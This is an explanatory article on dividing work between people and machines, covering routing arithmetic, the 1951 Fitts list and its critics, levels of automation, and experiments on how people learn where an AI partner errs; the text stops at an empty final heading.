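# Complementary strengths in human-machine teams: dividing work by knowing where each partner is weak

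## What does it mean for a person and a machine to have complementary strengths?

A human-machine team is a person and a machine that share a task and a measure of success. The machine can be a simple risk score, an image classifier or a large language model, as long as its answers can be checked against the truth in the same way as the person's. Complementarity means that each partner is right on some cases where the other is wrong. A team with complementarity could in principle do better than either partner alone, if each case went to the partner less likely to get it wrong. Allocation means assigning tasks, cases or steps to the person or the machine. Early attempts at allocation, such as a 1951 list of human and machine abilities, divided up whole kinds of work, while much current research is about assigning individual cases.

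A familiar example is a program that flags hospital patients who may be about to get worse. The 11 hospitals of the RWJBarnabas Health system use one called the Epic Deterioration Index, which recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes from the vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age in the electronic record. When a patient reaches the highest-risk category, an alert goes to a rapid response team, which decides what to do. The death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced the program, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. The hospitals also trained staff and set up the automatic alerts as part of the same effort, so it is unclear how much of the fall is due to the risk score.

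Those figures don't show whether the program and the staff pick out different patients. *Developing and Validating a Prediction Model For Death or Critical Illness* (Verma, Pou-Prom and colleagues, 2023) tested this at a hospital in Toronto. On weekdays a research assistant asked doctors and nurses which of their current patients were likely to die or need intensive care, and the researchers compared the answers with the output of a neural network. The clinicians and the network had nearly the same F1 score, a measure that balances emergencies caught against false alarms, at 0.33 and 0.32. But out of a typical 88 high-risk flags, they agreed on only 11.

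Patients flagged by only one side were at much higher risk than those flagged by neither. Of the patients whom only the network flagged, 34.8% died or entered intensive care, compared with 26.5% of those whom only a clinician flagged and 3.7% of those whom neither flagged. Treating a patient as high-risk if either source did so would have caught 49% of these events, about 16 percentage points more than the clinicians caught alone and 24 more than the network did. The researchers combined the two lists on paper, so the result measures the information available to a team, and no actual team achieved it.

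Two equally good judges can pick out very different patients. In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) trace differences of this sort to two sources, information and capability. Partners may have different information. A radiologist can talk to the patient, for example, while a program that reads X-rays has only the pixels. They may also differ in capability, meaning what they can do with the same information. People can learn a task from a few trials, and machines can pick up small variations across very large amounts of data. There is some evidence that information matters on the ward. In *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, researchers trained a model solely on messages between hospital staff. It predicted deterioration only modestly well, but combining it with the Epic Deterioration Index worked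 better than using either alone, which suggests that staff notice things missing from the parts of the record that the index uses.

### Who does what, and when

Teams can share work in three broad ways: the machine advises and the person decides, each partner handles different cases, or one partner hands tasks to the other during the work.

The ward program is an adviser. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes another, a classifier that predicts readmission to hospital and helps a doctor choose which patients to place in a costly outpatient programme. The classifier recommends a choice for each patient, and the doctor accepts or overrides it. To do this well, the doctor needs some idea of the classifier's error boundary, the dividing line between the cases a machine gets right and those it gets wrong. Suppose the classifier always errs on young patients with low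 blood pressure and is right about everyone else. Those patients are then a weak area, a recognisable kind of case on which a partner, human or machine, errs more often than elsewhere. Few weak areas are probably so clear-cut. If the classifier were right about one in ten of these patients, a doctor who knew the weak area perfectly would still override a few good recommendations.

The doctor relies on a mental model, a person's working beliefs about what the machine can do and when it fails. Where the mental model differs from the error boundary, the doctor will either accept output that is wrong, which is called over-reliance, or discard output that is right, which can do just as much harm.

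When partners take separate cases, the team needs routing, a rule for choosing whose answer to use in each case. Deferral is routing in which the machine passes a case to the person, as when a program reports on the clear scans itself and leaves the doubtful ones to a radiologist. Routing rules often rely on confidence. A machine's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the machine is right, so nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct.

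Driver-assistance systems are an everyday example of work that involves handovers, the moments when a task in progress passes from one partner to the other. Steyvers and Kumar (2024) note in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that drivers have to know when they must take over control. Under adaptive allocation, the machine or a supervising program shifts tasks between partners during the work, whereas under adaptable allocation the person does. Handovers also raise a difficulty that fresh cases don't, because whoever takes over inherits a job that is half done and may be moving fast.

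### A hundred cases

Some simple arithmetic applies to all of this. Let a person and a machine each answer the same 100 cases independently, with these results:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 60 | 10 |
| **Person wrong** | 20 | 10 |

The machine scores 80 and the person 70. A manager who knew only those two scores would give every case to the machine and lose the 10 that only the person gets right. The ceiling is the score the team would reach if every case that at least one partner gets right went to a partner who gets it right. In this table it is 60 + 20 + 10 = 90.

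Overall accuracy cannot reveal the ceiling, let alone who should take a given case. Scores of 80 and 70 are compatible with quite different tables:

| Both right | Only machine right | Only person right | Neither right | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| 60 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 100 |

In the top row, the person can add nothing because the machine already gets right everything the person does. In the bottom row, perfect routing would leave no errors. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, also object to comparing experts and algorithms by a single number. They found that an algorithm with the better average can still be the worse choice on particular cases, and that which partner will do better is partly predictable. Without that predictability, there would be no basis for dividing the cases.

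Go back to the table with a ceiling of 90 and suppose that the machine answers everything except a batch of cases that go to the person. The batch includes 8 of the 10 cases that only the person gets right. It also includes 3 of the 20 that only the machine gets right. The team scores 80 + 8 − 3 = 85. As a general rule:

*team score = machine score + errors rescued − correct answers lost*

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, write the rule in probabilities. Call the machine's accuracy *m*. Let *r* be the share of all cases that go to the person and that only the person gets right, and *s* the share that go to the person although only the machine gets them right. The team's accuracy is then

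*m* + *r* − *s*, which in the example is 0.80 + 0.08 − 0.03 = 0.85.

When the person and the machine are both right or both wrong on a case, sending it to the person takes time but doesn't change the score. The choice of partner affects the score only on the 30 cases that exactly one of them gets right, and the machine is right on 20 of those.

That imbalance is why careless routing does harm. If we swap the numbers, so that the batch holds 3 of the 10 cases only the person gets right and 8 of the 20 only the machine gets right, the team scores 80 + 3 − 8 = 75. Sending a random half of the cases to the person gives the same result on average, since it rescues 5 and loses 10. Sending everything to the person rescues 10 and loses 20, which gives 70, the person's score alone. The same rule applies to advice. A doctor who replaces a wrong recommendation with the right answer has rescued an error,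 and one who rejects a correct recommendation for a wrong answer has lost one.

The score of 75 can count as a success or a failure, depending on the comparison. Augmentation means that the team does better than the person alone, and 75 beats 70. Synergy means that the team does better than both the person alone and the machine alone, a test that 85 meets and 75 fails. Augmentation is often easy to achieve. As Steyvers and Kumar point out, many studies pair people with a machine more accurate than they are, so a person would improve simply by accepting every suggestion. In the example, that policy yields 80 without any judgement by the person. Steyvers and Kumar reasonably ask why the person should be involved in such a case, legal and ethical reasons aside. Synergy is much harder to achieve. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites 106 experiments in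 which, on average, the team did worse than its better member.

The literature uses "complementarity" and "synergy" inconsistently. Steyvers and Kumar use "complementarity" for the outcome in which a team performs better than either member alone, and so does *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026). Distinguishing this outcome, synergy, from the condition of having complementary strengths is useful because a pair can have very complementary strengths and never achieve synergy.

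The ceiling holds only if the team's answer is always the person's or the machine's. Partners who exchange reasons may get past it by reaching an answer that neither proposed. Hemmer and colleagues imagine a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour and a program that finds no cancer. After each learns what evidence the other used, they reach the correct diagnosis, a benign tumour. In the paper's worked example of 25 cases, the machine alone gets 12 right. The team takes 3 correct answers from the person, solves 3 cases that both had got wrong, and gets 2 wrong that the machine had right, for a total of 16. A fuller version of the rule therefore adds a term for newly solved cases, which is always zero when each case is simply routed to one partner.

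### Different errors, and a way to tell them apart

Steyvers and Kumar observe that a team can miss synergy either because the potential was never there or because the person did not make use of it. They suggest testing for this by statistically combining the two partners' independent answers and comparing the result with what the person decided after seeing the machine's advice. If the statistical combination fails to beat the better partner, using the advice better is unlikely to help much.

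Whether the potential exists depends on how much the partners' errors overlap. Guo and colleagues define error correlation as the tendency of two partners to be wrong on the same items, and give the example of two radiologists who trained at the same institution and share its rules of thumb. Some overlap is normal. In the 100-case table, unrelated errors would coincide on 6 cases (30% of 20%), and the actual figure is 10. Shi and colleagues report real data from 3,957 questions on matters such as deception, bias and unsafe actions. Groups of three people, voting, got 62.5% right and the language model Sonnet got 65.3%. Only the people were right on 12.7% of the questions and only the model on 15.5%, so a team that always chose the correct answer when either partner had it would score 78.0%. Both were wrong on the remaining 22%, whereas unrelated errors would have coincided on about 13%. Despite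 this considerable overlap, the team could still have gained up to 12.7 points over the model alone.

People and machines may make similar errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared numerical forecasts by people and by language models and found that their errors were positively correlated. Telling the models to concentrate on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. The paper's mathematical results explain why this matters to someone who does not know exactly how good the machine is. If the machine's forecasts track the truth to at least a known minimum degree, and its errors are not positively correlated with the person's, a cautious adjustment towards the machine's forecast is sure to help on average. If the errors are positively correlated, that guarantee holds only when the machine is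 good enough and the person poor enough to make up for the correlation. The case for using the machine then rests mostly on the person's weakness, which Byun and Wilder describe as a move towards automation.

Calibrated confidence does not solve the separate problem of telling the errors apart. A machine that gave 80% confidence on all 100 cases would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be useless for routing. Routing needs a signal that differs between the 10 cases that only the person gets right and the 20 that only the machine gets right. Shi and colleagues looked for such a signal in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human-machine pairing. Even with the best-scoring routing rule picked for each combination after the fact, the teams averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better partner.

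## Why did fixed lists of human and machine tasks fall out of favour?

In the hundred-case example, a manager who knew only the two overall scores would give all the work to the machine. For decades engineers divided work in a similar way, but they compared people and machines separately for each kind of work. For instance, they asked whether people or machines were generally better at calculating, and gave all the calculating to whichever was better. Engineers call dividing work this way function allocation, where a function is any job the whole system has to do.

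### The 1951 list

The best-known list of this kind is about air traffic. The US Air Navigation Development Board wanted a research plan for the control system of the future, and ten psychologists wrote one. Paul Fitts edited the result, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951). It contains a comparison of people with the machines of the day on eleven abilities, which engineers now call the Fitts list. Some of the entries have not lasted:

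| Ability | Better in 1951 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | People | Overturned: sensors can register single particles of light |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | People | Overturned for many tasks, such as recognising faces |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | People | In doubt: programs that learn can find solutions nobody planned |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling what is relevant | People | Overturned |
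| Reasoning inductively, from examples to a general rule | People | Overturned as a general claim: machine learning does this |
| Exercising judgement | People | In doubt: statistical predictions often rival those of experts |
| Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly | Machines | Holds |
| Doing repetitive, routine tasks | Machines | Holds |
| Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely | Machines | Holds |
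| Reasoning deductively, including calculation | Machines | Holds |
| Doing many things at once | Machines | Holds |

All the entries that have failed or come into doubt are on the list of things humans do better. Fitts and his colleagues half expected this, writing that nobody could foresee what future machines could do. They argued that people were better at improvising because a machine would try only as many kinds of solution as its designer had planned for, which was true of computers in 1951. As evidence of human eyesight, they noted that a person can see a match flare 15 miles away on a dark night. For the machines' advantage in speed, they cited an experiment in which disoriented pilots needed an average of 1.55 seconds after seeing their instruments to start levelling the aircraft.

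Designers who took the list literally assigned each function to whichever partner was listed as better at it. In an airport control room, for example, the functions include tracking each aircraft's position, calculating when it will arrive, checking that no two flight paths cross, and deciding what to do when a pilot reports smoke in the cabin. Positions go out of date within seconds, so they need to be stored briefly and then erased completely, which is a machine's strength. The machine also gets the arrival times, because they are a calculation, and the flight path checks, because they are routine. Deciding how to respond to the smoke takes judgement, so that goes to the controller. Engineers then build the equipment, the airport trains its controllers for the remaining work, and the division stays the same until someone replaces the system.

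A designer who follows this recipe ignores differences between cases, like the manager with the two scores. The 1951 report was more cautious than many of its users. It stated that much more information was needed before anyone could settle the best division of labour, and that costs, training and maintaining human skills would also matter.

### Jordan's objection

In 1963, Nehemiah Jordan accepted that the facts in such lists were correct but objected to comparing people and machines at all. To compare them on a function, an engineer has to describe it in terms that apply to a machine. Once the description is exact enough, someone can build a machine that meets it, and eventually that machine will do better than the person. A designer who works through the list item by item will therefore tend to remove people from the system altogether. Jordan thought people and machines were complementary,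 because people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are the reverse, so a designer should ask how the two can work together.

Fitts had already noticed the same paradox in 1962, when he wrote that an engineer who understood how a person performs a function could presumably build a device to do it as well or better. He also called his own attempt at a list trivial and somewhat misleading.

Nobody can write down exactly how people recognise a face, yet machine learning programs now learn to do it from examples. Work that is hard to describe is therefore no longer safe from automation, which has greatly weakened Jordan's contrast between flexible people and inflexible machines.

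Jordan was also probably wrong to reject all comparison, since any routing rule depends on it. The list's flaw is that it compares whole abilities. Rating either the clinicians or the neural network in the Toronto hospital "better at spotting danger" would not have helped divide the patients between them.

### The work that remains

Another objection is that a designer who automates everything possible leaves the person with whatever remains. J. C. R. Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* had already noted in 1960 that the operators of some large computer systems mainly handled functions that had proved infeasible to automate. Bainbridge (1983) worked out the consequences in *Ironies of Automation*, mostly for industrial plants that run continuous processes.

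A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will try to eliminate them, but someone still has to do the tasks that the designer cannot think how to automate, which can be an arbitrary collection. In practice, the operator is left to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

Taking over from a machine requires practice. When experienced operators change a plant's output, they make few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new level, whereas with inexperienced operators it swings back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a machine do this may have lost the skill. Being out of practice is especially bad at takeover because something has usually gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling.

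The operator also needs to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge observed that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in suddenly has no time to do this. Later experiments have measured this loss of awareness. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that the next generation would never have that experience.

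Monitoring a machine is no easier, since studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace the human monitor, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

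A deeper difficulty also applies to current AI systems. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, it is hard to see how the operator could judge whether a particular decision is right. The computer may weigh more factors than a person can follow, and do it faster. Bainbridge called judging such decisions an impossible task, but it is impossible only if the operator has to be better than the computer in every area. An operator who knew a few of the computer's weak areas could still help.

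Bainbridge agreed with several earlier writers that the Fitts list was "no longer sufficient", because it left out how people and computers would work together and how operators would keep their skills and motivation. Suggested remedies included a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice where that was unrealistic. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extended this criticism to their own field, where they see training, procedures, design and automation as solutions that can make a problem worse.

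Much of this was already in the 1951 report. Fitts and his colleagues warned that people who monitor machines get bored and sometimes fall asleep, and that pilots who rely on the autopilot may lose their skill at flying by hand. They recommended that machines monitor people instead. For example, equipment could prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Bainbridge's criticism is therefore fair when applied to designers who used the list on its own, but less fair when applied to the report as a whole.

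Designers of modern flight decks have largely done what the report warned against. Johnson writes in *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, a report for NASA, that they give automation almost every possible function in normal conditions and leave the rest to the pilots. Pilots retype instructions from air traffic control into the flight computer and watch for anything unusual. They remain responsible for the outcome, even though they sometimes lack the information or the means to overrule the machine.

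### Does a machine simply replace a person?

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (the initials stand for "men are better at, machines are better at"), Dekker and Woods (2002) disputed the assumption behind all such lists that a function can pass from a person to a machine while everything around it stays the same. They argued that automation transforms the way people work, and that people have to adapt their skills and routines to it. They concluded that better lists would not help, and that designers should ask how to make people and automation "get along together".

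Johnson describes a crash at Nagoya in 1994 that illustrates their point. The autopilot was in a mode for abandoning the landing and climbing away, while the first officer was trying to continue the approach. The autopilot controlled the engines' thrust and the horizontal stabiliser, and the first officer controlled the elevators, so the two were working against each other. The first officer felt strong resistance but didn't know it came from the autopilot, and the autopilot couldn't recognise what the first officer was trying to do. The aircraft crashed and people died.

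Splitting the aircraft's controls had created a new task, keeping track of what the other partner was doing, which neither partner was able to do. A table of who controlled which part of the aircraft could have been correct in every row and still omitted this task. New tasks like this can cancel out the labour that automation saves. Johnson cites a 1989 study by Earl Wiener in which advanced automation increased pilots' workload by replacing manual work with more mental work.

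I expect few engineers would dispute this, but it gives them little to build with. Someone still has to decide whether the pilot or the autopilot moves the stabiliser. Gavan Lintern made this complaint, arguing that researchers who give up on function allocation cannot expect engineers to take them seriously. *Function allocation in complex systems*, a 2013 article, proposes a more practical approach that keeps allocation as an explicit stage early in design, but involves several groups of people in the decision and revises it repeatedly.

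### The case for the list

Despite its critics, the list and its variants were still the most widely used allocation technique among practitioners, according to a 1997 review. In 2014, Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou set out to explain why the list had lasted. They treated it as a scientific theory about which functions designers automate, and judged it by six criteria that cognitive scientists use for their own models: whether its assumptions are plausible, its explanation fits what is already known, people can understand it, it is simple, it describes existing data well, and it predicts new data.

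De Winter and Dodou concluded that the list does well on all six criteria. Its central assumption, that designers automate a function once machines surpass people at it, matches what has happened in aviation, robotics and driving. Machines mostly collect the data and handle routine control, while people diagnose, plan and decide. More detailed models are more precise but less general. A 2008 model, for example, estimates a driver's workload from age, speed and the curve of the road, and uses the estimate to delay messages from the car. This may be useful in a car, but it does not help with running a power station. De Winter and Dodou also credited Fitts and his colleagues with foreseeing most of the later criticisms, and accepted that some of the list's eleven entries were out of date.

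Their argument explains well why the list survived, but it is a much weaker reason for designers to follow it. A theory can correctly predict what designers will automate even if their choices make for bad teams, as this one does for the plants that Bainbridge criticised.

### A test with a robot arm

Experiments can provide better evidence of whether following the list helps. In *Fitts' List Revisited*, Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) tested it on blending, which means smoothing damage off a surface such as a fan blade. The list implies that the person should choose where to put the tool, which takes perception and judgement, and the robot should press down steadily with the right force.

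The 26 participants held a tool on the end of a robot arm and removed black rectangles, which represented damage, from a screen. Pressing harder removed the damage faster, up to a limit, and pressing where none remained created new damage. Each participant did five trials under each of four allocations. When the robot did the whole task, the participant supervised. The researchers had programmed the robot to stray off course at certain points, and the participant could press a button when it did.

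| Position / force | Median time (seconds) | Median new damage (points) | Usefulness (−2 to 2) | Participant's own autonomy (1 to 21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person / person | 110.0 | 0 | 0.18 | 20.5 |
| Person / robot | 112.9 | 21 | 1.04 | 18.5 |
| Robot / person | 109.3 | 12,368 | −0.01 | 6.5 |
| Robot / robot, person supervising | 90.7 | 5,269 | 0.66 | 4.5 |

The split that follows the list took about as long as its reverse and caused much less new damage, although results varied widely between participants and the difference in damage only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.04). Participants also found it less frustrating and less physically demanding. When the robot chose the position, they had to react to its movements, and their sense of autonomy fell sharply.

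The recommended split, however, was no faster than a person doing the whole job by hand, and it caused no less damage. It did save physical effort, which may be reason enough to use it in a factory. Only the allocation in which the robot did everything saved time, and Mol and colleagues had tuned that robot to work near the limits of human physical ability. They didn't test the robot without a supervisor, so we can't tell from the results whether any of these teams achieved synergy.

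Participants rated supervising second for usefulness and satisfaction. This is weak evidence against Bainbridge, because five trials of about 90 seconds total less than eight minutes, well short of the half-hour after which attention fails. Mol and colleagues also caution that long periods of supervision might be less welcome.

### Levels of automation

The robot experiment gave each function entirely to one side. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank had already proposed a less rigid approach, a scale of ten levels on which a person and a computer can share a single function. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, describes the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a shortlist at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its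 suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts by itself. It always informs the person at level 7, does so on request at level 8, and decides whether to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also applied the scale separately to different stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The hospital program from the previous section, for example, is near the top of the scale for the first two stages because it collects the patient's data and calculates the risk without human help. It is near the bottom for deciding on treatment, because the rapid response team makes that choice. The Fitts list cannot describe such a mixture within one function.

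Cummings finds that the levels gave engineers a language for discussing designs, and notes that nobody meant them as rigid rules. But the levels still have much in common with the list. The designer normally picks a level in advance, although later researchers let the machine or the person change it during the work. One level also covers every case of a function, easy or hard. And because the scale mainly describes who has authority, it describes poorly how two partners help each other at the same moment. Cummings gives the example of the airliner that lost its engines and landed in the Hudson River in 2009. The captain judged the river a better choice than a nearby airport, while the flight control system kept the aircraft trimmed and calculated the best gliding speed.

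The levels also leave Bainbridge's question about judging the computer unanswered. At level 5 the computer acts only after the person approves, but approval is a safeguard only if the person can tell which suggestions are likely to be wrong.

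## Can people learn from experience where a machine is weak?

If nobody has written down a computer's weak areas, the person who approves its suggestions has to learn them by noticing its mistakes as they work together. Bansal and colleagues, who described the readmission classifier, used an online game to test how well people can do this. The computer's weak areas are the only thing players have to learn in the game.

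### Marvin and the small circles

Objects of different shapes, colours and sizes come down an assembly line, and the player decides whether each one is defective. A machine called Marvin recommends an answer. The player can accept it or press a "compute" button, which always gives the right answer. Accepting pays 4 cents if Marvin is right and costs 16 cents if Marvin is wrong, while computing pays nothing. The player then sees the result. The researchers assigned the defects at random, so practice can teach players when to trust Marvin but not how to recognise a defective object.

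Whether to accept depends on how often Marvin is right about that kind of object. If the share is *p*, accepting earns on average

4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 16 cents,

which is zero when *p* is 0.8. A player should therefore accept Marvin's answer for any kind of object on which it is right more than 80% of the time, and compute the rest. More generally, if a correct acceptance gains *G*, a wrong one costs *L* and checking pays nothing, the break-even accuracy is *L*/(*G* + *L*).

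A companion experiment in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) set Marvin's overall accuracy at exactly 80%. Accepting everything then earns nothing on average, the same as computing everything, so all of the profit comes from knowing the error boundary. A player who knows exactly which fifth of the objects Marvin gets wrong can compute those, accept the others and earn 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object.

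One player's record shows how slowly people can learn where a machine is weak. In this player's game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. Early on, the player accepted Marvin's answer for a small red circle, lost 16 cents, and started computing small red circles. The player kept accepting advice about small blue circles, though, and made several more wrong decisions before learning to compute those too. After another mistake on a small red circle, the player finally treated all small circles alike and played perfectly. Most of the mistakes came before round 45.

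This was about as simple as a weak area can be, with two conditions, no exceptions and only three visible features. If each feature has two possible values, there are 12 rules of this form, because there are three ways to pick two features and four combinations of values for each pair. A mistake on a small red circle leaves three candidates: small and red, small and round, or red and round. A second mistake, on a small blue circle, leaves only small and round. Someone who knew the rule's form could therefore have identified the rule after two mistakes. The real player didn't know its form and had to remember earlier objects while judging new ones.

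The player's first mental model was too narrow because it covered only the red circles. A mental model can also be too broad. A player who distrusted every small object would avoid the 16-cent penalties but would give up 4 cents on each small square.

Players in general did learn, and their earnings moved closer to those of a perfect player over the rounds. This result probably slightly overstates how well people learn. Each version of the game had 25 players, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't making an effort. That filter would also remove people who tried to learn the boundary and failed. Players also saw the result of each decision at once, whereas a doctor may wait 30 days to find out whether a patient comes back to hospital.

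### Which weak areas are easier to learn

Two machines with the same accuracy can differ in how easy their errors are to learn. Bansal and colleagues varied two properties of the error boundary, parsimony and stochasticity, and one property of the task, the number of features a player could see.

Parsimony is how simple the boundary is to describe. "Red and square" is more parsimonious than "red and square, or small and round", and players scored higher when the boundary was one such combination rather than two.

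For a given number of visible features, scores rose as a combination gained conditions, even though "small, red and square" takes longer to state than "red and square". Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors becoming more specific. Their paper on updates, however, describes boundaries with fewer conditions as easier to learn. Both could be true if longer rules are harder to work out but mistakes about them do less harm. Either way, a designer can't judge how learnable a boundary is just by counting the words needed to describe it.

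Stochasticity is how far the errors depart from a clean rule. In the small-circle game, the rule separated Marvin's errors from its correct answers perfectly. In other versions Marvin was sometimes right about objects that fitted the rule, and in one version it was also sometimes wrong about objects that didn't. The payoffs show what a player who knew the rule would earn by accepting Marvin's answer in each version:

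| Errors on objects that fit the rule | Errors on other objects | Average for accepting a fitting object | Average for accepting another object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent |

In every row, the best policy is to compute the objects that fit the rule and accept the rest. In the first three versions, the share of players who decided correctly rose over time, although more exceptions made learning harder. In the last version, it stayed close to half and improved very little. Errors on both sides of the boundary make the rule hard to find, because a player who loses 16 cents can't tell whether the object belongs to the weak area or the loss was bad luck. They also reduce the reward for finding the rule, since accepting the safe objects earns an average of only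 1 cent.

Real weak areas probably look more like the last row. Bansal and colleagues give several reasons why a machine's errors may seem random to the person working with it. The machine may use information that the person can't see, so a classifier may treat two cases differently even though they look identical to a doctor. The outcome may also be partly unpredictable.

Finally, scores generally fell as the number of visible features rose. Three two-valued features allow 12 rules with two conditions, five allow 40 and ten allow 180. Adding a feature to make the machine more accurate may therefore make the team worse, if people can no longer work out where the machine fails.

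For this reason, Bansal and colleagues recommend accepting a small loss of accuracy in return for errors that people can learn. The payoffs suggest that this trade can be worth a lot. If a machine's errors follow no visible pattern, a player has to accept everything or nothing. Such a machine would have to be right 96% of the time to earn as much as a fully understood machine with 80% accuracy, because 20 × 0.96 − 16 = 3.2. The harsh penalty accounts for part of this gap. If a mistake cost only 4 cents, 90% accuracy would be enough.

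### One machine, many jobs

Marvin does one job and has one weak area. A general-purpose system may answer trivia questions, correct grammar and plan a holiday, and its error rate may differ for each. People seem to find these differences hard to learn, partly because they expect a machine to be about equally good at everything.

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 people to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or a language model. The researchers chose models that were about as accurate as the human partners on each topic, so a well-informed participant would have given both kinds of partner similar scores.

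A third of the participants never saw real scores. They expected a human partner to beat them by 0.8 questions out of 12 and a machine to beat them by 3.0. The others saw the real scores after each set and adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets, then much more slowly. After all 16 sets, they still rated the more accurate machines about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate people.

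To find out what participants believed about separate topics, Kelly and colleagues adapted item response theory, which exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In its basic form, a person's score on a set of questions depends on ability minus difficulty:

*score* = *f*(*a* − *d*),

where *f* turns the difference into a number of correct answers, with some random variation. The researchers fitted this equation to participants' guesses about their partners, so that *a* became the ability a participant believed the partner had. One version gave each partner a single ability, and another gave a separate ability for each topic. The second version was better at predicting guesses that the researchers had held back, for machine partners as well as human ones. People do notice that a machine is better at some topics than at others.

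Participants expected a machine's abilities on different topics to be much more closely linked than a person's, although the true pattern across topics was similar for both. This made some of their estimates worse. Participants with one of the less accurate machines initially underestimated it at mathematics and video games. After the first round of feedback, they lowered their estimates by a similar amount on all four topics, including those two. By the end, their estimates for each topic had not reached the true values and were still too close to the machine's overall average.

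Kelly and colleagues ran the experiment in January 2023, when most people had little experience of language models, so starting expectations may be different now. Later evidence suggests that the habit has persisted. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people a simulated assistant for three tasks in random order: finding grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. Each person did ten rounds of each task. The assistant's answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. In each round, participants either answered for themselves or let the assistant answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the assistant was to get the next one right.

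Participants' estimates partly carried over from one task to the next. Someone who finished one task with an estimate 10 points higher than another participant's began the next task 3 to 4 points higher. When the researchers left participants' earlier estimates out of the analysis, the assistant's actual accuracy on the previous task predicted the starting estimate for the next. Because the order of tasks was random, a tendency for some people to be more optimistic than others can't explain this second result.

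Biswas and colleagues count any carryover as a departure from rational behaviour, which seems too strict. A system that plans travel well may also be better than average at other tasks, and it is sensible to give that some weight. But a general impression is weak evidence of how well the system will do a particular task. Here, good results with pictures encouraged people to trust the assistant on grammar, where it was usually wrong.

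Within each task, people also learned too slowly. Bayes' rule determines how far new evidence should move a belief. The researchers treated a participant's starting estimate as if it came from *n* imaginary earlier rounds, so that a larger *n* meant a more stubborn belief. They worked out *n* from participants' own statements about how far one right or wrong answer would shift their estimate. In round *t*, the correct step is then

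(*outcome* − *previous estimate*) / (*n* + *t*),

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose that a participant starts at 70% with *n* = 10, and the assistant gets its first answer wrong. The estimate should fall by 0.70/11, or about 6 points. On average, participants moved only about half as far as the rule required, with results between 0.47 and 0.52 depending on how the researchers handled inconsistent statements.

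The shortfall adds up over a task. If the assistant gets 3 of 10 answers right, Bayes' rule lowers this participant's estimate from 70% to (7 + 3)/(10 + 10) = 50%. Someone who updates at half that rate would finish at about 60%, twice the assistant's true accuracy on grammar. Part of the gap may be measurement error, because people are not very good at predicting their own reactions, and noise in the benchmark makes updating look slower than it is. Still, these beliefs affected how participants divided the work. They handed over more rounds when they thought the assistant was accurate, and fewer when they felt confident in themselves.

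People who use real chatbots also report mixed reactions to errors. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that hallucinations (fluent but false statements) had not changed their trust, while 20% reported a minor drop and 31% a significant one. Unchanged trust isn't necessarily a mistake, since many participants described being generally confident but somewhat cautious, though general caution doesn't help people decide which answers to check.

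### The consultants and the jagged frontier

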